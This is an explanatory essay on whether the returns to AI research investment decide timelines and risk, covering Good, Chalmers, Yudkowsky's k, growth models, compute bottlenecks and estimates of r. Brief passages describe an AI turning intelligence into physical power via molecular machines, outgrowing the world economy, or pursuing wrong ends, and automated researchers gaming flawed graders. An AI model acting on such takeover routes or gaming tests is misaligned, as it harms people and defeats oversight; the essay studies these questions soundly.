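# Do the returns to cognitive investment matter for decisions about AI timelines and risk?

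## What are the returns to cognitive investment?

AI systems become more capable because people spend resources on them. Developers buy computing power (compute), pay researchers to find better training methods, and increasingly use existing AI systems to work on their successors. This spending is called cognitive investment, whether the input is compute, research work, money or AI labour. It is called cognitive reinvestment when the input is the AI's own work. The returns are more capable AI and what that AI can then do in the world.

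Estimates of these returns differ enormously, from an AI system that can improve AI far surpassing human ability within days to one that improves a little and then stalls. The disagreement could change forecasts, such as the year in which AI can do the work of human AI researchers, and also what a government, laboratory or funder ought to do. But a forecast can move by twenty years without changing the best action, because the same precaution can be worth taking on either date.

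### Marginal and cumulative returns

The marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of input, and the cumulative return is the total output so far. Suppose a laboratory spends its money in equal instalments and scores its models on an open-ended scale. The first instalment adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every instalment raises the score, but the total approaches 20 points without ever reaching it.

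If instalment number *n* instead adds 10/*n* points, the gains run 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. These returns also diminish, but the total has no ceiling. It passes 20 at the fourth instalment, 50 at the eighty-third, and any other figure eventually. So knowing that returns diminish doesn't tell us whether the total has a limit, which is what most people want to know. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that a system that can always improve can improve without limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) relays the computer scientist Toby Walsh's point that an AI system might improve itself infinitely often while the overall change in its intelligence stays bounded.

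Whether returns diminish also depends on how intelligence is measured. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim of diminishing returns needs to specify a scale. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) conceded that if an argument for explosive growth works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

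### Three curves

People who argue about "the returns" often mean different relationships. There are at least three, so it helps to name them.

The *investment curve* relates compute and research work to AI capability. On some tasks it looks flat. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. But hardware is only one of several inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares two chess machines by Elo rating, a scale on which a fixed gap in points means a fixed chance of winning. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4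 billion. Better algorithms allowed it to gain about 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power.

The *reinvestment curve* describes how AI capability leads to better AI. Its slope depends partly on how much of the research the AI does. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example. If Google makes its search product 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google's work speeds up by 0.05% and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak to notice. It would be much stronger if the product made the same staff 10% more productive at everything.

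"Better" is ambiguous here as well. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that recent models often track how efficiently an AI system uses compute to do research at a human level. He says these models describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that there is still no proper model of growth in intelligence itself.

The *power curve* describes how power over the real world (money, discoveries, weapons, influence over people) depends on AI capability. The usual example is humans. Yudkowsky notes that humans have roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and seem to get far more than four times the real-world return. He also warns against inferring a curve from that comparison, since most of the difference between the two brains is almost certainly in their algorithms rather than their size. Some of the extra return may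 also be a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations.

A flat investment curve can go with a steep power curve, as a chess example shows. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo points (a round figure, for illustration) and two equally matched programs play for money, so each expects to take half the stakes. One doubling raises a program's expected share to about 60%. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, add 700 points. That raises the program's rating by only about a quarter, but it raises its expected share of the stakes to about 98%.

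The power curve then flattens too, because only 2% of the stakes are left to win. The value of extra ability depends on how strong the opposition is. The example shows only that the two curves can diverge. Real power is not a single game played repeatedly, and greater skill cannot remove many of the obstacles to it, such as a shortage of materials or the time it takes to build a factory.

Chalmers points out that an explosion in programming ability need not bring an explosion in the ability to wage war, make peace or be happy. He thinks whether those abilities rise together is a substantive question that cannot be answered by showing that one of them has grown.

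### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

The idea behind the reinvestment curve entered the debate before anyone drew the curve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotation there, but Bookmate's extract from Bostrom includes Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how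 to keep it under control. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had described the same mechanism in 1959.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". His premises imply that a machine could design a better machine, but not how much better it would be, so a series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy them.

Chalmers identified the missing assumption and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound and eventually produce systems far more intelligent than any human. He listed ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so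 that a 10% increase yields 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that halving continued forever, every generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would approach only about 21%.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he still leaned towards the thesis. His evidence was that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This evidence is thin because it is a single comparison, from a time when the field was new and its easiest ideas had not yet been found. If returns diminish, later designers would have fewer easy ideas left to find.

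His other, better defence is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to get far beyond human ability, and a hundred might be plenty. He also showed that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as there is some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and some capacity people care about that rises with it. These two requirements correspond closely to the reinvestment curve and the power curve.

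### Yudkowsky's k and his three scenarios

In a 2012 reply to critics, which Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis "the key issue". Yudkowsky's 2013 report tried to restate it as a quantitative question. He defined returns on cognitive reinvestment as the ability to invest computing power, faster computers or improved algorithms to yield cognitive work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) still uses that definition.

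He illustrated this with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, releasing more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the pile that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

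The pace was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, those released at once, *k* was 0.9946, just short of self-sustaining. With a prompt *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long the return takes to arrive as well as on its size, and Ord's recent analysis treats that delay, which he calls the generation time, as pivotal. Waiting for a new chip factory would slow an AI system's improvement much as the delayed neutrons slowed the reaction, but a system that can rewrite its own software would not have to wait.

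Yudkowsky said plainly that he meant no argument by analogy. He used *k* to label three positions that people actually held.

In the *intelligence fizzle*, *k* is below 1. The argument for this is that most problems involve searching exponentially large spaces, so *w* units of work improve performance by only log(*w*). Reinvesting the gains therefore hardly helps. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and the third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001. In the accompanying scenario, people build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human workers remain cheaper.

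In the *intelligence combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries. The argument depends on the assumptions that replacing human brains with computers changes nothing essential, and that no single AI system matters much compared with an economy of billions of people. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double in between a month and a year. That is much faster than any growth in history, but it leaves people some chance to react.

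In the *intelligence explosion*, prompt *k* is well above 1. The argument for this position is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and that humans have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture or science in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could. Yudkowsky, who favoured this position, listed what it assumes. The AI must get large gains from doing computer science better than its inventors, using hardware that it already has or can quickly obtain. It must be able to keep reinvesting until it is far ahead of humans. It must then be able to turn its intelligence into physical capability; his example was designing proteins that build molecular machines.

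The last of those suppositions is about the power curve, and it does not follow from any value of *k*. The fizzle scenario also combines separate questions, since AI could stop improving itself and still replace a great many skilled workers if it were cheap. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his spectrum of positions collapses several independent dimensions into one. He also did not think history would supply a single rule. Chess ratings rose linearly with exponential growth in computing power, while Intel's exponentially growing research budgets produced chips that improved exponentially, and faster than the budgets grew. These findings are compatible because they concern different inputs and outputs.

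Later economic models have a similar threshold at 1 for the returns parameter *r*, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) explains that when *r* is below 1, each round of progress yields less research input than the next round requires.

### Arrival date and takeoff

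"When will advanced AI come?" can be a question about the arrival date or about takeoff. The arrival date is when AI can do the work of human AI researchers. Takeoff is the period between that date and the point when AI far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI's improvements to AI make further improvement faster and faster.

Forecasts of arrival and takeoff can vary independently. One person may expect arrival in 2030 and a takeoff of twenty years, while another expects arrival in 2050 and a takeoff of one year. Chalmers estimated the two separately. He said AI as intelligent as an average human would come "before long", meaning within centuries, and the steps beyond it "soon after", meaning within decades. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good was wrong about arrival, but that error doesn't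 affect the strength of his argument about takeoff.

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). At a point he called crossover, the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort, so its gains in intelligence drive further gains.

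Thorstad objects to Bostrom's suggestion that recalcitrance might fall quickly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper, fifty years of diminishing gains in intelligence from better hardware indicate that recalcitrance has been rising. This objection has force for hardware but less for software, which accounted for Deep Rybka's five hundred extra points.

The formula also shows roughly which curve matters most for each forecast. Until AI can do the researchers' work, people and money supply most of the effort, so the arrival date depends most on the investment curve. After that, the length of takeoff depends most on the reinvestment curve. The reinvestment curve also affects the arrival date, because AI that already does part of the research brings that date closer.

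### The dispute over whether it matters

In his report, Yudkowsky calls questions about these returns "highly relevant to policy choices". As one reason, he considers a proposed AI design that prefers not to improve itself faster than its programmers can verify. There is little point in building it if improvement is inherently slow, but it might decide the outcome if improvement can be very fast. More generally, he associates larger returns with greater "policy-dependent variance", meaning that good and bad outcomes lie further apart and depend more on what people choose beforehand.

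Even he thought only part of the curve mattered. He argued that once an AI system has molecular nanotechnology and is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, its further growth is "mostly irrelevant to present-day policy", because what happens next depends mainly on the system's preferences.

Others hold that there is reason for concern about AI whatever the returns turn out to be. They argue that AI of roughly human ability, running fast and in very many copies, could do great harm if it pursued the wrong ends, even without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers partly supports this view, saying that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

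The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether to worry and the other is about what to do. A person can be equally worried at every value of *k* but think the self-limiting design is worth adopting at only some values.

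## How do returns decide whether AI research done by AI speeds up or slows down?

Yudkowsky's *k* separates growth from decay, but it doesn't measure how long each round of AI improvement takes. We can work that out from a small model with one equation for what research achieves and another for how fast AI does the research. Most economic work on the subject, including *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The version below is about the simplest.

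### The simplest model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency, so that when *A* doubles the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *I* be cumulative research input, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

*A* = *I*^*r*

with units chosen so that both quantities start at 1. If *r* is 1, doubling the research doubles *A*. If *r* is 0.7, it multiplies *A* by 1.62, and if *r* is 1.5, by 2.83. Read the other way round, the equation gives the price of progress. To double *A*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is 1.59 when *r* is 1.5, 2 when *r* is 1 and 2.69 when *r* is 0.7.

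Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Research then accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*:

d*I*/d*t* = *cA*

where *c* is a constant. Every time *A* doubles, the AI researchers work twice as fast.

The two equations together give the time between doublings. Each doubling of *A* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, and AI now does that research at twice the speed. So it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. At *r* = 1 the factor is exactly 1, and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings come faster and faster, and below 1 they come more and more slowly. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the times in months are:

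| Doubling of *A* | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 39.4 |
| First five together | 40 | 60 | 119 |
| First ten together | 52 | 120 | 642 |

The slowest case takes about three times as long as the fastest to complete five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient. It takes about twelve times as long to complete ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient (more than fifty years, compared with four years and four months). The value of *r* therefore has a fairly small effect on the timing of the first few doublings, but matters much more later.

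When *r* is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 58 months. No real system will do that, so 58 months is mainly an upper limit on how long the model can hold. When *r* is 0.7, progress slows but never stops. This slowdown is much milder than the one logarithmic returns produce in Yudkowsky's fizzle.

Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number does not double the pace of progress. Tadepalli includes this penalty in his model. If doubling the research effort raises the pace by only 41% and *r* is held fixed, five doublings take about 48, 60 and 83 months in the three cases, instead of 40, 60 and 119. The threshold stays at 1, but an *r* below it slows progress less.

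### A jump in speed at the start

The table starts when AI takes over the research, and its first doubling takes as long as it would have taken human researchers. This assumption is probably wrong, because a laboratory that automates its research may suddenly get far more research done.

Suppose human researchers double software efficiency every 12 months, and automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months, so the first five doublings finish within a year. The ninth doubling is the first to take longer than 12 months. When it begins, less than three years after automation, software is already 256 times as efficient as it was at the start.

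Progress can therefore be very fast for a period even if *r* is below 1. With a tenfold jump and *r* at 0.7, the first five doublings finish more than two years sooner than with no jump and *r* at 1.5. The accelerating case doesn't pull ahead until the tenth doubling. The size of the jump and the value of *r* are separate unknowns, and the jump can easily matter more for the first year or two after automation.

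### What the simplest model leaves out

The simplest model assumes that better software raises the output of AI researchers in full proportion. Cunningham and colleagues relax this with a condition that has three factors. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. AI progress sustains its own acceleration, in their model, if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

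The return to research corresponds to *r*. The simplest model in effect sets the product of the other two factors to 1. If that product is 0.5 instead, *r* must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

These factors can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than with others, which could produce what they call "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes use the same amount of compute, and AI reduces the amount needed for only one of them. Progress is quick at first, but even if that process eventually needs no compute, the total only halves. Even a real acceleration measured during the spurt would therefore be a bad guide to progress over the next decade.

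### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing one small cluster may spend most of their time waiting for results. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, this bottleneck is one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive an acceleration.

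How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and any extra of one is useless. When the elasticity is high, clever researchers can make progress with few experiments.

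Take a laboratory whose research depends equally on both inputs, hold its experimental compute fixed, and multiply its labour. Research output then grows by these factors:

| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double the output.

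Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold. If the elasticity is above 1, compute stops mattering in the long run and *r* must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* times labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so *r* must exceed 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If it is below 1, research effort can't grow past a fixed limit, and software can explode only if progress would have accelerated even with a fixed staff of humans, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

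If the elasticity is low, even the fastest case in the first table can become one where progress slows down. Once labour is so abundant that only compute limits research, each doubling at *r* = 1.5 takes about 1.6 times as long as the last.

Even with a low elasticity, how much progress comes before the ceiling depends on which input is scarce when automation arrives. In the example, research output could only double because labour and compute started with equal weight. If compute had a weight of one tenth, meaning that the laboratory was short of researchers and had chips to spare, the same elasticity of 0.5 would allow a tenfold rise. A compute bottleneck therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large jump in research output.

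People disagree about the elasticity because they picture research differently. Some expect it to be high because they think better researchers design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn a lot from small models. Others expect it to be low because they think researchers must eventually test their ideas in large, expensive runs.

Whitfill and Wu formalize the second picture by counting experiments instead of chips. The number of experiments near the frontier is research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model, adjusted for how well results from smaller runs carry over. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. On this definition, better software does not allow more experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiment and the frontier model by the same proportion.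 As frontier models grow, the same chips can run fewer experiments. Counting chips and counting experiments lead to opposite estimates of the elasticity, so it matters a good deal which picture is right.

### Training time

An improvement in training methods doesn't help the AIs doing the research until someone trains a model with it. In the simplest theoretical model, this training takes no time.

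Suppose instead that every doubling of *A* requires a three-month training run, and that the run never gets shorter. With *r* at 1.5, research time still shrinks towards zero, but the interval between doublings can't fall below three months. Growth therefore settles at a steady exponential rate of about sixteenfold a year. That is still extremely fast, but *A* no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, and people outside the laboratory have some time between generations.

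Developers can shorten the training run, though. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. A developer who splits the gain evenly cuts training time by 29% with each doubling of efficiency and uses the rest to improve the model. Acceleration can then continue, at a slower rate. So the delay that Ord calls the generation time stops an explosion only if it cannot shrink below some minimum, for instance because part of the process depends on people checking the results.

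### Scarce practice data

The bottlenecks described so far slow research down. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different problem, which is that automated research might go very fast and still fail to produce AI that is good at most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. He thinks recent progress has come from building training environments one at a time, each aimed at a particular weakness. For most economically important work, AI companies have writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. A model can learn to predict every word of a president's biography, including the account of how he won office, without ever practising winning an election. Reed compares this to training a chess program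 on commentary rather than games.

Reed argues that algorithms that learn more from less data don't help if the relevant data doesn't exist, since any multiple of zero is zero. He has two objections to the idea that AI could simulate the practice instead. First, an AI system that doesn't yet understand a task can't judge whether its simulated attempts are any good. Second, for many tasks the missing information is what other people want and know, which they reveal only when they buy, vote or refuse. He takes this second point from Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal knowledge that no central planner has.

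Another, more ambitious reply is that automated researchers could invent a system that learns on the job as people do, release it, and let it catch up quickly. Reed doubts that these researchers could tell good learning methods from bad ones without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

Reed makes an exception for coding, because in coding the text is the work itself. This exception matters a great deal, since AI research consists largely of code, and AI companies can use that code themselves. Even if Reed is right, AI could still improve AI software in a feedback loop. But he denies that this loop, confined to a data centre, would quickly produce AI able to cure diseases or run large companies. He thinks AI would first have to be deployed across the economy, or AI companies would have to rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

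Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility formally. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. Of the two, only narrow capabilities enter the condition for software progress to accelerate. Broad capabilities also accelerate if software gains keep carrying over to them, but this effect could weaken as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow progress may eventually spill over into broad capabilities.

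Reed calls his claim about what data companies hold partly a guess. His argument depends mainly on how much skill carries over from tasks with plenty of data to tasks with little, and he has no estimate of that. If a lot carries over, "zero data" is rarely an accurate description, because experience of related work helps. Companies are also already deploying AI widely, so the real-world signal he asks for arrives during the automated research as well as after it.

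His best evidence supports a broader conclusion than he draws. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This is a failure of measurement within coding, the field he exempts. If automated researchers optimise against tests like this one, some of their gains in AI research will also be illusory, and the loop will be weaker than its scores suggest.

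### Growing hardware and ceilings

The simplest model fixes the number of chips in order to isolate software. In practice companies keep buying chips, which matters most when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the compute that runs AI researchers doubles every year, software settles into steady exponential growth, doubling about every five months. (For any *r* below 1, the growth rate of software approaches *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of compute.) Steady growth in hardware can thus prevent the slowdown that an *r* below 1 would otherwise cause, but it can't produce permanent acceleration.

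If better software alone can't make progress accelerate, growth in hardware would also have to speed up. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two loops that could do this, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. In their model, the strengths of the loops add up. If software contributes 0.7 and the economic loops contribute 0.4, the total exceeds 1 and progress accelerates, though neither would be enough alone. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop because it takes time to build factories and power stations.

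Ceilings on improvement can slow progress. Forethought points out that progress goes to infinity in simple models, but real software and hardware have effective limits. Some of these limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, they can improve only by a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have a long way to go.

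A limit on software improvement matters most when *r* is high. If software can improve at most a thousandfold, the case with *r* at 1.5 reaches that limit after about 52 months, so the forecast changes from infinite progress to a thousandfold gain. With *r* at 0.7, the limit is more than half a century away and hardly affects the forecast. Anyone who believes *r* is high therefore also needs to estimate how much further software can improve.

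### Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for Forethought, simulates software progress from the point where AI can fully automate AI research, with compute held fixed. The outcome depends on three uncertain quantities: how much faster software progress becomes when the automated researchers start work, the value of *r*, and the distance to the effective limits of software. The simulation repeatedly draws values for all three, and *r* falls as software approaches its limits. Tadepalli, who compares published estimates, lists Davidson and Houlden's central value for *r* as 1.2 and their range as 0.4 to 3.6.

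Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They measure a year of progress at recent rates, which reflect improvements in both software and compute, so software alone would have to produce as much progress as both did together.

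These results fall between a stall and an explosion within days, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. A simulation run can exceed three years of progress in one year without an *r* above 1 if the initial jump is large enough. Reaching ten years of progress in one year requires either a large jump or strong returns, as well as enough room below the ceiling.

The percentages reflect the input ranges chosen by Davidson and Houlden, who say that guesswork and judgement heavily influence the results. The simulation starts with full automation, so it doesn't predict when that will happen.

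### Better researchers or more of them

An especially controversial step in the simulation is converting better AI researchers into an equivalent number of additional ones. Software progress makes AI researchers cheaper to run, so a laboratory can have more of them, and it also makes each one better. The simulation needs the conversion because the value of *r* comes from historical data on what happened when more human researchers joined a field.

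The model converts researcher quality into numbers of researchers in small steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a slightly better researcher speeds up progress as much as tripling the number of ordinary ones, and that tripling the number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps make progress about 11 times as fast, which the model represents as 729 times as many researchers. The conversion only requires each further step in quality to make progress another 1.5 times as fast. It can hold even though 729 times as many ordinary researchers would get in each other's way long before they made progress 11 times as fast.

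Critics reply that there is no data on this, because humans did all past research. An AI system that has absorbed nearly everything ever written might easily make discoveries that no human could. In that case, no number of ordinary researchers would be equivalent to it, and the historical record of diminishing returns would understate what it could do. It is equally possible that the gains per step shrink above the human range. Either way, the simulation assumes a constant factor, and that assumption is itself a claim about the returns to intelligence.

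Tadepalli also objects to the conversion, but his conclusion points to less explosive growth. If quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he models research as a range of tasks instead of a single stock of researchers. In his model, progress can raise either capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) or efficiency (the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

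Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, so the outcome depends on the slower of the two. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating 90% of them raises research output at most a hundredfold, however many AI researchers there are. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. In this model AI never does quite all of the research, but an explosion is still possible provided that the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

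Tadepalli still uses the conversion within each task, where he treats doing the work better and doing it more cheaply as the same thing. He considers this easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole. That is true at least for routine programming, but the original objection still applies to a task such as choosing a research direction, where one excellent decision may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

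Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody understands well how research output depends on the intelligence of the researchers, but that a laboratory could still measure how much its research speeds up when its models improve slightly. This would show whether the loop is accelerating now, but not what happens several generations later, when the AI researchers are unlike any that the laboratory has measured.

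## What do the measurements say about the returns?

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over AI research, because people have been improving software for decades. If research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, researchers can calculate *r* from the two growth rates alone. Suppose research input triples every year. Software then becomes about 2.2 times as efficient each year if *r* is 0.7, and about 5.2 times as efficient if *r* is 1.5. Even rates that far apart are hard to distinguish, because the public data on frontier AI are poor for both research input and efficiency.

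This kind of estimate describes the investment curve, because people did the research. It is evidence about the reinvestment curve only if AI researchers will face the same returns that people did.

### Estimates from past software progress

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how many Elo points each update adds. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, measures efficiency by converting those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12.

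Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs for a class of logic problems. For each field it had only one data point, the average rate of improvement over several years, which it used to update a fairly vague prior. It measured research input by the number of authors publishing in the field. All four median estimates were above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin.

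In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson give central values for these fields and a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. In one survey of many classes of algorithm, the median efficiency gain was 28% a year. Over several decades the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an *r* of about 4. They warn readers to be especially sceptical of this number.

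| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.54 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Algorithms in general | Programmers and graduates | About 4 | None |

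Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because chess has the best data, whereas Eth and Davidson rely more on computer vision because it is closer to frontier AI. The choice matters a lot because the chess interval includes 0.7 and excludes 1.5, while the vision interval includes 1.5 and just excludes 0.7.

Neither result is strong enough to rely on that heavily. The number of chess tests depends on both the developers' ideas and the computing power needed to try them, so it doesn't show what more developers would have achieved on the same machines. The vision estimate uses one data point, so its interval depends heavily on which values Epoch AI considered plausible beforehand. Counting authors also ignores any change in the average author's ability. The vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the simple model of an intelligence explosion depends on the computing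 power used to run one.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. They think *r* could be up to twice as high because better training methods combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software tools built around a model. They think it could plausibly double again because software progress also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess is about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them the vision estimate is 1.4.

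### Estimates from frontier language models

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same ratio to frontier AI. They assume that research staff and chips both roughly triple each year, and they adopt an estimate that software efficiency triples too. This makes the return to research about 1, which is the threshold. But they also list several other published estimates of software progress. The table shows the value of *r* that each would imply if research input triples every year.

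| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods together) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods together) | 2.1 |

Depending on the estimate used, *r* can therefore be below 0.7 or above 1.5. Research input is also uncertain, because estimates of staff growth at leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold a year and count all employees, not just researchers.

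Research input may also have begun to grow faster recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, research input is growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same software progress would imply a lower *r*. They leave this out of their calculation because they don't know how much of the research budget it represents. Their efficiency estimate also dates from 2024, before coding agents were important.

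### Researchers and compute grew together

Most of these records come from periods when researchers had increasing computing power. A software explosion, as Eth and Davidson use the term, would have to happen with the number of chips fixed. It's hard to tell from the historical record whether it could, because the numbers of researchers and chips rose together. If both triple every year, total research input grows at the same rate whether researchers contribute a tenth of that growth or nine tenths.

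Eth and Davidson respond by lowering their range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. They add that fixed hardware could make returns diminish faster than they did in the past. Each new generation of chips let researchers look for algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before, so they may have found new easy improvements each time. With fixed hardware, the easy improvements would run out.

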